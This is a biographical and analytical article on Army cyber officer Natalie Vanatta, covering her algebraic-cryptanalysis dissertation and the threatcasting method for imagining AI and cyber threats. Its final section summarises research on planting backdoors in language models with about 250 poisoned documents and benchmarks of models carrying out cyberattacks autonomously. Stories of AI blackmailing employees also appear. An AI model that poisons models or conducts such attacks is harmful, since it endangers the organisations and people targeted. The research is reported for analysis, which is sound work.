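# Natalie Vanatta: Army cyber officer, researcher and futurist

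## Mathematics, Army service and the Army Cyber Institute

Natalie Vanatta is a United States Army cyber officer with a doctorate in applied mathematics. They have spent much of their later career at the Army Cyber Institute (ACI), a research centre at West Point, the Army's officer academy. The institute studies cyber problems the Army may face in the next three to ten years. Vanatta and the futurist Brian David Johnson developed threatcasting, a workshop method in which a mixed group imagines threats ten years ahead and then works out how to prevent, reduce or recover from them.

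By 2017, workshop participants were writing stories about AI as a tool of surveillance, coercion and attack, some years before chatbots made such worries common. Vanatta had an unusual background for this work, having spent years running military networks and written a dissertation on how to break the cipher that protects much of the world's data.

### Signal officer

In *A Year of Cyber Professional Development* (2015), Vanatta recalled joining the Army before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vanatta served in signal units. Signal officers plan and maintain the radio, satellite and computer networks that connect commanders to their troops, and have to keep them running when equipment fails or an enemy interferes. Quite junior people can have much of this responsibility. *Signal officer connects troops in the Middle East* (Lowry, 2019) profiled a first lieutenant at Camp Arifjan, Kuwait,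 who was helping to keep 10,000 US service members connected.

Vanatta had worked in Kuwait twelve years earlier, as a captain commanding the 228th Signal Company. An Army photograph taken at Camp Arifjan, DVIDS's *Former 228th Signal Company commander leaves lasting impression* (2007), shows Vanatta talking to officers at a career seminar Vanatta had designed. According to the caption, Vanatta had spent two years in the Middle East and had just left to start a doctorate. The fullest biography of Vanatta, in the threatcasting textbook that Johnson wrote with Vanatta and the producer Cyndi Coon, lists two other early posts: platoon leader in Germany and battalion operations officer in Italy. A platoon leader leads a few dozen soldiers, a company commander leads perhaps a hundred or more, and an operations officer plans a battalion's work. These are normal posts in an Army officer's career,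 but leaving that path for a doctorate in mathematics is much less common.

### Breaking a cipher with algebra

Vanatta, by then a major, received their doctorate in June 2013 from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a Navy-run university that teaches officers from all the services. Their dissertation, *Solving multi-variate polynomial equations in a finite field* (2013), was about a way of attacking modern encryption. David Canright supervised it (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Natalie Elizabeth Vanatta*). Earlier students of Canright's had worked on the same problem, including Mantzouris (2009), a Greek naval officer whose master's thesis was on whether algebra could break the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 2001 and that now protects a large share of internet traffic.

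A cipher scrambles a message through a fixed, public series of steps that depend on a secret key. Someone who has both the plain and scrambled versions of one message can write every step as an equation, with the bits of the key among the unknowns. Solving the equations reveals the key. Cryptographers call this an algebraic attack. It is attractive partly because it needs so little material, sometimes a single matched pair of texts, while statistical attacks can need enormous numbers of them. When Vanatta took up the problem, there were also some indications that adding more rounds of scrambling to a cipher might not protect against algebraic attacks as well as it does against other kinds.

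The equations belong to a finite field, which is a number system with a limited stock of numbers in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. The smallest such field contains only 0 and 1, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. "Multi-variate polynomial" means that there are several unknowns and that they may multiply one another. A very small system of this kind would be:

xy + z = 1

x + z = 0

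Trying all eight combinations of 0s and 1s would solve it, but algebra is quicker. The second equation gives z = x, so the first becomes xy + x = 1, or x(y + 1) = 1. A product equals 1 here only if both factors equal 1, so x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1.

Eight combinations are easy to try. But AES with its shortest key, 128 bits, has 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and no foreseeable computer could try them all. An algebraic attack would need a faster way to solve a system with thousands of unknowns, and mathematicians know of no fast method that works on such systems in general.

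Most steps in AES are easy to handle because they only add bits together or move them around. Nearly all the difficulty comes from a table that replaces each group of eight bits with a different group of eight. One encryption with a 128-bit key uses this table 200 times, including 40 times to prepare the key.

Vanatta's keywords include "MRHS" (multiple right-hand sides), a way of writing equations that suits a cipher built around a table. The solver lists the table's 256 pairs of inputs and outputs and requires the unknown bits to match one of them, rather than turning the table into complicated polynomials. In the small system above, the first equation permits four values for (x, y, z): (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). The second permits only (0,0) and (1,1) for (x, z). Striking out every entry in the first list that has no match in the second leaves only the solution, (1,0,1).

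On a real cipher, the striking out soon stalls with many entries left in every list. The solver then has to merge equations, replacing two lists with a longer one that holds all their compatible combinations. Two lists of 256 entries can produce one of 65,536, and four can produce one of more than four billion. Two more of Vanatta's keywords, "multi-agree" and "multi-link", appear to refer to versions of the striking out and the merging that work on several equations at once.

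Vanatta tested the techniques on AES and on Square, an older and closely related cipher. Because nobody can run a full-sized attack to completion, she also built a model to estimate how long the techniques would take on large systems. They were "comparable with a brute force technique", and Vanatta knew of no other purely algebraic attack on AES shown to be as efficient.

An attack that only matches brute force doesn't endanger anyone's data, because brute force against AES is hopeless. It also doesn't break AES, since cryptographers would consider the cipher broken only if an attack clearly beat brute force. But earlier algebraic attacks did worse than trying every key, so matching brute force is a real advance for the method if the time estimates are right.

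### Vicenza and the new Cyber branch

By 2014 Vanatta was in Vicenza, in northern Italy, with the 509th Signal Battalion. They served as a battalion operations officer, very probably in this battalion. Vanatta set up a year-long cyber operations course there for soldiers and civilians. Their article about the course is the best evidence of how they thought about preparing for the future before threatcasting existed.

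The article opens by criticising Army units for rehearsing typical scenarios, often at great expense. A brigade might take thousands of people and more than 400 railcars of equipment to the Mojave Desert for 28 days to fight a scripted enemy. Vanatta thought that little of this stretched leaders' ability to "handle the unknown", and that the Army could not keep paying for it as budgets shrank. The article proposes a long-established alternative, a professional reading programme, with outside speakers joining by video link to save money.

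Vanatta chose cyber as the theme partly because nobody agreed on what the word meant. Networked computers were also described as the "Achilles heel" of the modern military, because commanders depended on them and so needed to know how to protect them and how to train people to work without them. The group met roughly once a month. It started with the Army's definitions, then read a beginner's manual of hacking, and then heard from an Army intelligence officer about actual intrusions into military networks. Later sessions covered how to plan a cyber operation and what would count as victory in a cyber war. In November, a lawyer from ACI explained how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations.

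For the June session, Vanatta assigned Cory Doctorow's novel *Little Brother*, in which the US government suspends parts of the Bill of Rights to protect the public from terrorists. The officers argued, without agreeing, about when, if ever, their oath to the Constitution would oblige them to stand up to the government. For January 2015, Vanatta planned a role-play in which each participant would have to decide whether to release Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Threatcasting later took a similar approach, using stories to make people face decisions before they are real. Vanatta was doing this two years before the first threatcasting workshop.

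Vanatta called the course "a resounding success", citing growing attendance, the arrival of senior planners and good discussions. This is reasonable evidence that people valued the course, but little evidence that anyone became better at dealing with the unknown. It is hard to see how a volunteer effort of this size could have measured that.

One of the autumn sessions dealt with the Army's Cyber branch, which was created in 2014 and would soon change Vanatta's own career. It was the Army's first separate branch for officers and soldiers who specialise in cyber operations. Pressure for one had been building for some time. Lushenko notes in *The U.S. Army and the Future of U.S. Cyberwarfare* that the Defense Department declared cyberspace an operational domain, meaning a place where forces fight, in 2011, four years before it adopted a cyber strategy. The Army already had people who could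 work in cyberspace, but they belonged to other branches, such as Signal, which ran the networks, and Military Intelligence, which studied the adversary's. Since an officer's branch largely determines their training, postings and promotion, someone could become expert in cyber operations and then go back to a job that didn't use those skills.

The new cyber branch had no experienced officers, so the Army had to draw them from older branches. One officer, whose biography the Irregular Warfare Initiative publishes, enlisted in the Signal Corps, took a commission in military intelligence, ran shifts at the National Security Agency's centre for breaking into foreign networks, switched to cyber in 2014 and later worked at ACI. In Vicenza, warrant officers from the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence explained how the Army had designed the branch and planned to staff it, and Vanatta's group discussed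 where signal work stops and cyber work begins. Vanatta also moved to cyber, from Signal. The author note in Vanatta and Johnson (2018), a technical paper on threatcasting, already describes Vanatta as a cyber officer.

### At the Army Cyber Institute

ACI had helped with the Vicenza course from the start. Its director, Colonel Gregory Conti, suggested books to read, and the institute paid for some of them. Vanatta later joined its staff, and by July 2017, when they published *Envisioning the Future to Empower Action*, they were its deputy chief of research and an assistant professor. In 2017 and again in 2021, they were a Distinguished Visiting Professor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's own. The agency may have wanted them for their expertise in attacking AES, but that is only a guess.

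Public sources do not give dates for Vanatta's commission, transfer to the Cyber branch or arrival at ACI, or overall dates for the postings to Germany and Italy. Vanatta also holds degrees in computer engineering and systems engineering, but their biographies omit the schools and dates. Nearly six years passed between Vanatta's departure from Kuwait and the doctorate, and it is unclear whether they spent all of that time in Monterey. There is also no public account of what they taught or researched at the NSA.

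The Army Cyber Institute says the United States has "struggled to envision" how technologies from civilian life would change combat. The institute's job is to do research and advise Army leaders so that the change comes faster. It is supposed to look for solutions where the Army is not already looking, and to work with companies and universities as well as soldiers. A biography in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes Vanatta's role as bringing those groups together on problems three to ten years away. This work is rather far from finite fields and has more in common with the Vicenza course, where Vanatta had spent a year persuading busy people from different professions to talk to one another about cyber.

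Vanatta's threatcasting work still involved some mathematics. Vanatta and Johnson describe how Nolan Hedglin, a West Point cadet, began turning one of the threatcasting stories into a computer simulation for an honours thesis in mathematics in 2018. Hedglin proposed agent-based modelling, in which a program gives each user, attacker and defender simple rules of behaviour and then lets them interact. The aim was to find out whether the countermeasures proposed in a workshop would have any effect. Hedglin only started a proof of concept, but a completed simulation would have tested the countermeasures in a way that a discussion among experts cannot.

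Vanatta also wrote about who should defend against cyberattacks. An army can guard a border, but private companies own most American networks, and one employee's careless click can let an attacker in. The Vicenza group had already debated how far the state should force individuals to secure their own part of cyberspace, and how to give civilians a stake in its security. In her 2017 article, Vanatta accepts that government must protect the nation but emphasizes what households, companies and professional communities can do for themselves. That leaves open who is responsible when they fall short, which is probably the harder question.

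If defence depends on all these groups, planning for it should include them. The Army Cyber Institute's *A Widening Attack Plain* says that in August 2016 the institute brought together people from government, business and universities to model the digital threats of 2026.

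## How Vanatta and Brian David Johnson began threatcasting, 2016 to 2017

Before she came to threatcasting, Vanatta had taught mathematical modelling at West Point, and she doubted how far such models could go with cyber problems. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018), which appeared in print in the Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation in 2019, begins with an example from an introductory class. In 1941 Admiral King, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, used a mathematical model to work out which ships the United States should build first for a war in two oceans. A planner can count ships and knows roughly what each kind can do, but it is much harder to list the weapons and targets of a cyber conflict ten years away, or even the people who might start one.

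Other kinds of military forecasting had not done well either. The paper cites a 2011 speech in which Robert Gates, then defence secretary, told West Point cadets that since Vietnam the country had never once correctly predicted its next military engagement. There is no public account of how Vanatta met Johnson, who had spent years on a commercial version of this problem.

### A method from the chip industry

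In the early 2000s Johnson was chief futurist at Intel, the chip maker. Intel needed about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, according to *Threatcasting*, the method's textbook (Johnson, Vanatta and Coon, 2021). It therefore had to commit to a chip long before anyone knew how people would want to use computers when the chip came out. Johnson worked out steps that would lead towards good futures and away from bad ones. Other parts of the company used the results to plan hiring, find partners, look for firms to buy and write patents.

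Johnson then took the approach to public bodies, working with the US Air Force Academy on cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous devices and nuclear proliferation, and with the Federal Emergency Management Agency on wildfires and earthquakes. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so the disaster planners had to think about how to limit the damage and recover from it. Threatcasting groups still have to do the same for every threat they imagine.

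Johnson had the ten-year horizon, the interest in negative futures and some military experience before the first workshop at West Point. He had also written a book about science fiction prototypes, which are short, plausible stories about a person in a place experiencing a future technology or threat. Backcasting was in the academic literature by 1990. It means starting from an imagined future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it or prevent it.

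Vanatta's contribution is harder to identify because no public source divides the credit. Vanatta helped sort the results of the first workshop, gave one of the expert talks at the second, and was first author of the 2018 paper. That paper explained the procedure to people who build military models and connected it to the Army's own planning categories, such as doctrine, training and equipment. For *Thinking Like a Futurist*, a 2021 doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, Brown still found little academic writing on threatcasting and took the basic description of the method from Vanatta and Johnson. Vanatta's clearest contribution in these years was probably helping to turn one consultant's practice into a written procedure that others could follow and criticise.

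### The workshops at West Point and Tempe

The August 2016 workshop at West Point lasted two days. The Army Cyber Institute lists 25 participants, including Johnson. Thirteen came from the institute, including Vanatta, and three from elsewhere in the Army or West Point. The other nine included people from Citigroup, the New York Police Department and an art college, as well as Chris Claremont, who wrote X-Men comics. The participants divided into seven teams and produced fourteen futures.

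The teams worked from seven pieces of research. A psychologist explained how people detect threats, a supply-chain specialist described weak links among small suppliers, and Johnson spoke about artificial intelligence and "sentient tools", machines that can make sense of their surroundings and the people using them. Three others covered ground warfare in 2050, terrorists' use of technology, and the design of a more peaceful internet. The seventh was a set of cybersecurity scenarios for 2020 from the University of California, Berkeley.

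On 14 February 2017, Arizona State University launched the Threatcasting Lab, which develops the method and runs workshops under Johnson's direction. The Army Cyber Institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) promised two sessions a year for five years, alternating between the east and west coasts, and invited professionals from any sector to apply for the next session.

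That session took place in Tempe, Arizona, on 1 and 2 May 2017. According to the Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017), 47 participants created 22 futures, although Brown counts 23. The group was larger and more varied than the first, and included academics, cadets and staff from the Secret Service, Army Cyber Command, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One. One of the six talks was a TED talk by the writer Sam Harris on whether people could build AI without losing control of it. Vanatta gave the last talk, which drew together ideas from interviews with other experts.

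### The method, phase by phase

The textbook divides threatcasting into six phases, numbered zero to five. The 2018 paper has four, because it doesn't count preparation and combines analysis and output into one phase. It follows one group from Tempe, number 1214, through most of the process.

In Phase 0, the preparation phase, the organisers settle the topic, the research question and where they will apply the findings. They ask senior leaders and outside thinkers what worries them most, or what nobody seems to be working on. They then choose experts to record 10- to 15-minute talks, and also choose the participants and draw up the worksheets. For Tempe, they had announced the subjects by February: AI, the growing difficulty of covert intelligence gathering, the complexity of code, and the division of work between people and machines.

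In phase 1, research synthesis, participants listen to the talks and then break into groups of three or four. Each group writes down the important points, what each might lead to, whether that would be good or bad, and what "we" (which can mean the group, an organisation or the whole human race) should do about it. In Tempe this produced six numbered lists of 10 to 20 points each.

In phase 2, **futurecasting**, each group rolls a 20-sided die to pick one point from every list, so that people can't choose points to suit a future they already have in mind. The Tempe lists allowed 19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20 combinations, or about 9.4 million, of which the workshop tried 22. Group 1214's rolls included an unregulated arms race to build the first super-AI, rising danger to people with security clearances, and a society of separatists who had rejected AI.

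The group then fills in an effect-based model, a worksheet for recording who is threatened, where, how and with what effect, starting with one person's life and working outwards to the threat. Group 1214 invented Gill, a technology billionaire whose American team is building an AI to distribute electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend, now president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades Gill to move the team there. When the AI comes online in 2027, the researchers discover that the host government is using it to direct a robot army that is attacking a neighbouring country's electrical grid. The friend has been passing the technology to the government. The team, now in danger, asks the United States for help.

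Next, the group looks at the same events from the adversary's side and identifies the obstacles the adversary faced and the technology, training and support the attack needed. Gill's hosts wanted the Americans because they lacked expertise in AI and robotics. They also needed a complicit manufacturer to build the robots without raising suspicion. Moderators, usually trained futurists, go round the groups and question whether the stories are plausible.

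In **phase 3, backcasting**, the group works back from the event to the present and marks gates and flags along the way. Gates are actions that defenders control, such as passing a law or redesigning a system. Flags are events outside defenders' control that show the threat is getting closer, and they should be hard or impossible to reverse.

Group 1214 proposed three gates. The first was for governments, with help from universities and industry, to learn which AI research could have military uses and warn the researchers. The second was for countries to secure their infrastructure and build in spare capacity. The third was to make AI research an open, collective effort that no single country or company controls. Vanatta and Johnson call the third gate aspirational. A worse problem, which the published example doesn't mention, is that open research would have given Gill's hosts some of the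 expertise they lacked, and that lack was their main obstacle.

The flags are also uneven. One was market demand speeding up AI development, and another was private companies becoming able to run space and cyber operations as well as states can. The third was that the host country had plenty of money but little technology or regional influence, which is more a standing condition than an event anyone could watch for.

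Milestones set out what defenders should have done after four years and after eight. According to the 2016 report, success in 2026 requires measures in place by 2024, which in turn depend on measures taken by 2020. Vanatta's group at the first workshop wanted a national centre to which ordinary people, as well as companies, could report cyber threats. They called it a "community bulletin board for cyber". Their four-year milestone was a framework for sharing the reports, and their eight-year milestone was a set of detailed requirements, so under this plan the centre would still not have been built in 2024, two years before the threats it was meant to help with.

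Groups normally go through the second and third phases three or four times, with new rolls of the dice. They tend to get quicker at it, and the moderators push them harder each time.

**Phase 4, analysis.** After Tempe, four researchers spent 30 days reading the worksheets separately, without sharing their thoughts, to reduce the influence of dominant personalities. They then met for a day to argue about how to group their findings, and took another 60 days to do further research and write the report. Vanatta and Johnson (2020) explain in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting* that analysts also look for gaps, which are themes that the experts stressed but no group used.

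The main product of phase 5, the output phase, is a technical report, but the lab also makes briefings, short stories and comics. According to the 2018 paper, this is because senior leaders may not have the time or inclination to read the report but can take in a four-page graphic story.

### Why ten years?

Intel looked ten years ahead because of the time it took to make a chip, but Vanatta and Johnson give other reasons. Ten years is longer than most political administrations, executive appointments and projects last, and longer than most people's bosses stay in their posts, so participants can stop defending their current plans. It is also close enough that present research still applies. For the Army, it fills a gap between operational forces, which look less far ahead, and the long-term planners at Training and Doctrine Command, who look further. According to the textbook, ten years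 also leaves time to stop a bad future. Vanatta wrote soon after the Tempe workshop that the long view was "freeing".

This is plausible, but a later workshop raises some doubt. In February 2020 Johnson and Vanatta ran a session for over 60 people on how weapons of mass destruction and cyber threats might combine in 2030. Brown, who helped analyse the results, reports that most of the 15 groups began with biological attacks. Eleven of the models involved tailor-made diseases that could target particular populations or escape medical detection. Brown attributes this to the first news of COVID-19. Some of the recorded talks had dealt with bioterrorism and synthetic biology, so the news may not have been the only cause. Still, many participants seem to have based their scenarios for 2030 on that month's news.

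The moderators responded by asking for other kinds of weapon in the second round and for a focus on cyber threats in the third. The workshop ended with 44 models covering a much wider range. Brown defends the decision by saying that the sponsors had asked about the whole range of weapons, and stories about viruses alone could not have answered them. That seems right, but it also means the moderators partly chose the final mix of threats, so the number of stories about each weapon is not a reliable measure of what experts feared.

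### How far the results depend on people

Brown emphasises that participants and invited experts generate all of the data. At the first workshop, 16 of the 25 participants came from the Army or West Point, and the worksheet for sorting the results included a question about what the Army Cyber Institute could do. Unsurprisingly, the report found plenty for the institute to do. But it also concluded that the Army could not defend large parts of the threatened territory and in some places should not try, which a group seeking a bigger role would be unlikely to conclude.

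The choice of talks may matter even more, because the dice limit the participants' choices but not the organisers'. Each team at West Point had to use one point from every contribution, so Johnson's talk on AI fed into all the futures. In Tempe, at least four of the six talks were about AI or people's relationship with machines. The prominence of AI in both sets of results is therefore weak evidence of how these experts would have ranked it if left to themselves. Vanatta and Johnson say the narrowing is deliberate, because groups that try to model every threat get nowhere. That is a good reason to narrow the subject, but a workshop run this way can only explore a threat that someone has already decided to worry about. It cannot show that this threat deserves more attention than the ones left out.

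Brown was an Army officer who spent two years as Johnson's apprentice. Johnson sat on the dissertation committee, the Army Cyber Institute sponsored Brown's studies, and Brown thanks Vanatta among other colleagues for their help. Brown also assumes from the start that threatcasting works. This makes the dissertation weak as an independent endorsement, but it also makes it more striking that Brown admits struggling to reach the same conclusions as Johnson when trying to follow his way of analysing the worksheets.

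Brown had expected the same material and steps to give roughly the same results, and was bothered for some time when they did not. In the dissertation, Brown eventually treats the difference as "a feature" of the method, since analysts with different backgrounds notice different things. Brown also asked four experienced analysts to think aloud as they worked through the same three scenarios. Johnson had trained all four, and they had much in common, but they still worked differently because of their experience and outlook.

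Brown's defence is good if the aim is to collect ideas. It is less convincing when a report recommends where an agency should spend its money, because the agency can't tell which findings other analysts would also have reached. The four researchers who read the Tempe worksheets separately could have published how often they agreed before they met, but the 2018 paper gives no figure.

Vanatta and Johnson's general answer to such doubts is that threatcasting does not predict. They regard all the futures as relevant and look for patterns across them. The textbook quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. It also describes how Rhett Hernandez, a retired general who had attended the first workshop, met Johnson at West Point a few months later. Hernandez was excited that a piece of international news matched something the group had discussed, and said that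 this time they had a plan. The story suggests the workshop had prepared him for at least one event, but it is poor evidence of foresight, because nobody in it counts the misses and fourteen futures with dozens of flags will produce some matches by luck.

In their 2018 paper, Vanatta and Johnson propose checking whether a flag happened by the date a group expected and, if it didn't, asking why. They also suggest software that would search the internet for flags. But the published flags from 2016 have no dates, and some are very loose. One is "Global Recession", which could easily happen in any decade whether or not the imagined threats were getting closer. The report also allows analysts to move a future to a later date when a flag fails to appear, which makes it difficult to show that any future was wrong. The ten years covered by the first workshop are now over, so someone could count how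 many of its flags appeared, but they would first have to decide what counts as a hit.

In 2017, Vanatta made a more modest case for the method. She conceded that its solutions might look like common sense to engineers, but argued that the stories help to educate everyone else. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking non-technical people about cyber risks before and after they read one of the stories.

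## What the first workshops said about AI and cyber threats

In 2017 Johnson and Vanatta took the results of the West Point workshop to ShmooCon, a hacker conference in Washington. Their short paper on the Army Cyber Institute's session looked ahead to 2026. Most earlier cyberattacks had involved only data, through theft, spying and leaks. Johnson and Vanatta expected attacks to spread to people's social lives, to physical systems such as power grids, and to "kinetic" harm, the military term for violence. They called this whole range of targets the "attack plain". They thought "blended" attacks, which combine several kinds of harm, would do the most damage.

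### Milk, scanners and a dirty bomb

One story in the Army Cyber Institute's full report shows how such an attack might work. It takes place in 2025 in Brooklyn, where an AI runs the supply chain around the port. Three scanners check incoming containers for nuclear material. Terrorists have discovered that the scanners often fail in near-freezing weather, and they pay a port worker to tell them when it happens. One night two of the three break down. The spare parts are in a Pennsylvania warehouse, ready to ship unless something more urgent comes up.

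The terrorists then rent access to millions of hacked smart refrigerators, which all order dairy products at premium rates. The AI assigns its trucks to the most profitable orders, so the spare parts stay in Pennsylvania. The port has to fall back on random manual inspections, which gives the terrorists a 90% chance of getting a dirty bomb through. The bomb explodes before it reaches its target in the city center, but still causes mass casualties near the port.

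The terrorists can watch the supply-chain system and feed it false orders, but they can't alter it. The ShmooCon paper calls this danger a "war on reality". An automated system acts on a picture of the world it builds from data, so someone who corrupts the data can control what it does. The full report gives a real example from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US shares fell by about 1% and briefly lost $136 billion in value.

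The story also illustrates the paper's best-known phrase, "efficiency is easy to hack". Companies automate to cut costs and increase output, and investors reward them for it. An attacker who knows what a system maximises can therefore work out which false inputs will produce the behaviour they want. Johnson and Vanatta add that designers treat security as an afterthought and that many supply systems, because nobody has classed them as critical, lack the backups a power grid would have.

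Efficiency is only part of what goes wrong in Brooklyn, though. Spare trucks would have helped, but so would a simple rule that parts for a nuclear scanner come before milk. The slogan conflates a lack of spare capacity with a badly chosen goal, and the two problems need different solutions.

The AI is the victim in this story, but Johnson and Vanatta also expected attackers to use AI, mainly because no person or group could watch the whole attack plain. In their example, a protester takes down a system for political reasons and unknowingly creates an opening for a criminal gang or a foreign state. The attacker's AI detects the opening and either alerts its owners or exploits it on its own.

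### Norms, households and a tweet

The ShmooCon paper points out that no country or industry had an accepted practice for human oversight of automated systems. It calls for international norms, including rules for dealing with "bad actors" and minimum security standards for technology, because digital systems cross borders while laws and customs mostly don't. It also argues that an attacker's intent will become harder to judge as powerful tools become widely available. The paper doesn't explain why states that profit from cyberattacks would agree to such rules, or who would enforce them.

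A good deal of this part of the paper comes from Vanatta's group at West Point. The appendix to the Army Cyber Institute's report reproduces the worksheets on which four groups sorted the workshop's results. Vanatta worked with Fernando Maymi, Julia Rose West and Paul Maxwell, and their sheet contains the call for international norms and the point about intent in nearly the words that Johnson and Vanatta later used. The group also asked which skills people should keep in case "all the machines go dark", and how a person could question a machine whose decision made no sense. The two options they saw were to design machines that can simplify their reasoning for people or to train people to understand the machines. The material on false data came mostly from other groups.

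Vanatta was the sole author of a one-page article in the July 2017 issue of *Computer*, a magazine for engineers. It opens with a single tweet that ends the world as we know it in 2027. Vanatta never explains how the tweet does this, so the opening catches attention but doesn't work as a scenario, although the Associated Press hoax suggests one way such a disaster might start.

Vanatta wanted to reduce the number of openings attackers could use. Individuals could learn to recognise spear-phishing, fraudulent emails written for a particular victim. Companies could build security that covers factory machinery as well as office computers. The article says little about what government should do. This fits the 2016 finding that the Army couldn't defend the whole attack plain. It fits the Brooklyn story less well, because regulators and manufacturers can do much more than a family can about millions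 of insecure refrigerators.

### Weaponised AI in the Tempe report

Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues published the full report on the Tempe workshop, *The New Dogs of War*, in September 2017. It reduced the workshop's 22 futures to three threats.

The "dogs of war" are AI systems for surveillance and coercion. They could combine a person's social media, medical records, location data and security-camera footage into one profile, then search a company for the employee easiest to blackmail. In one story, a stranger on a London train shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video of herself. He wants her to slip a little code into the bank's trading bots so that they sell millions of shares at once and his friends can profit from the crash. The report also describes how an AI could do all of this without a human, much as ransomware does, but demand sabotage instead of money.

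Johnson and colleagues argue that public debate in 2017 focused on superintelligence and killer robots and neglected this simpler class of weapon. This is probably the report's most useful argument. Blackmail by AI needed no scientific breakthrough, and it would bypass technical defences by coercing someone who already had access.

The next threat is the "AI weapons factory" of the Gill story, in which researchers unknowingly build weapons for their hosts. Inspectors can look for a nuclear programme by tracking plutonium, centrifuges and physicists. An AI weapons programme may need only the same kinds of people and computers as a video-game studio, so inspectors could easily accuse innocent people or miss a real programme. The report suggests debating whether owners should have to register the hardware that enables AI, and whether an international body should make sure nobody turns AI into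 a weapon.

The third threat, "careless destabilisation", covers job losses, failures of medical AI and a general loss of trust in technology. Here the report warns that another country might develop "true" AI even a week before the United States, and it concludes that America has to be first. It also calls for more government research funding and more open sharing of results, and expresses the hope that nobody will use it as a reason to slow AI down.

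These recommendations conflict in two ways. Open research would help the weapons factories that the report says nobody can detect, and a race to be first would make it harder to set up an international body. The report doesn't discuss either conflict.

Another of its findings is that a human, not a machine, notices the attack in most of the futures. The analysts treat this as a theme worth investigating, but the finding is weaker than it looks because each group had to build its story around a person in a place, which made human heroes likely.

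Vanatta was senior adviser to the Threatcasting Lab and one of the four people who produced the report. No section carries Vanatta's name, but an appendix has an unedited machine transcript of their talk at the workshop. Vanatta told participants to expect computers and sensors everywhere by 2027, and asked whether anyone would still be able to keep an operation secret. They also said leaders would have to make decisions "at machine speed", and asked how people could learn to keep up.

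Near the end, Vanatta borrowed the "programmer archaeologist" from a science fiction novel set thousands of years from now. In the novel, software has so many layers that nobody dares replace it, and specialists spend their lives digging through old code for forgotten tools. Vanatta thought programmers in 2017 were already heading that way, because the person on call patches a system with whatever they happen to know.

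Vanatta also said that whatever people believed about machines taking over the world, they could "guarantee" it would not happen in the next ten years. This forecast followed a talk by Sam Harris on losing control of AI, and it directed the groups towards threats from people who use AI. It has held so far, though Vanatta gave no argument for it.

### The claims against the record of 2025 and 2026

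**Corrupted data.** The general claim has held up well. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on text that included malicious documents, to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that an attacker can set off later). Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to corrupt. In these experiments, about 250 malicious documents were enough for every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

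This differs somewhat from what the 2016 workshop imagined. The fake milk orders mislead a working system through its live inputs, while poisoning changes a model before anyone uses it. The experiments also show only what an attacker could do and aren't evidence of real attacks. Johnson and Vanatta deserve credit for stressing the weakness, but they were building on a problem that the 2013 tweet had already made public.

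In tests, AI can now often carry out the digital part of an attack by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan a whole attack, carry it out and recover from failures. The language model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

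The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether models can complete attacks alone. It uses simulated networks in which a model must carry out many steps in sequence, from first access onwards. These networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alerts, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could successfully attack a well-defended organisation.

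The full 2016 report predicted that "everyone can hack" and that attackers would need very little expertise. Now that models can do much of the hacking themselves, that looks like one of its better predictions. None of these tests involved physical harm, so they provide little evidence about blended attacks. They also don't show an AI waiting for a stranger's protest to give it an opening, which was the most original part of the 2016 claim.

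One statement in the 2016 report looks wrong. A group that didn't include Vanatta wrote that hacking would "scale linearly" and that attack and defence would stay in their current balance, though it asked in brackets whether its assumption was a good one. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models have exceeded that trend. The estimate measures capability rather than the number of attacks, so it doesn't strictly refute the group, but steady growth was a bad guide to the tools attackers would have.

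One warning sign in the 2016 report was automation good enough to make human oversight seem pointless or too expensive, followed by strong pressure to remove the human. The Army is now dealing with a mild version of this. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all work with AI agents still had a human in the loop, but that staff were deciding "daily and weekly" what the agents could do on their own.

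So the workshops chose the right issue, but it is harder to say whether they were right about it. A practice that one headquarters revises every week is clearly not the international norm that Johnson and Vanatta wanted. But they never described what such a norm would contain, and no event could prove "there is a need for norms" wrong. "Efficiency is easy to hack" is good advice for a designer, but it cannot be proved wrong either, because it has no date or measure.

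The stories are much easier to check, and they are less accurate. Driverless trucks were not commonplace in 2025, and refrigerators did not control New York's milk supply.

### Prediction and the general's story

Johnson and Vanatta would object to this kind of scoring, because they don't regard the futures as predictions. In their textbook with Cyndi Coon, they describe the goal as showing an organisation a range of threats it might not have known about, so that it can act. On this view, a wrong detail about trucks doesn't matter much if the story made someone think about supply chains.

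That is a fair reply, since a fire drill can be useful even if there is never a fire. But it makes success harder to define, because when an organisation acts on a warning and the threat never arrives, the action may have prevented it or the threat may never have been real.

The textbook's wording suggests a reasonable test of a workshop, which is whether it reveals threats the participants had not already considered and whether somebody then makes a better decision because of it. The organisers could check the first part by asking participants to list their worries before the talks begin. To check the second, they would need to follow particular decisions for years, recording who changed a budget, a design or a rule and whether the change helped.

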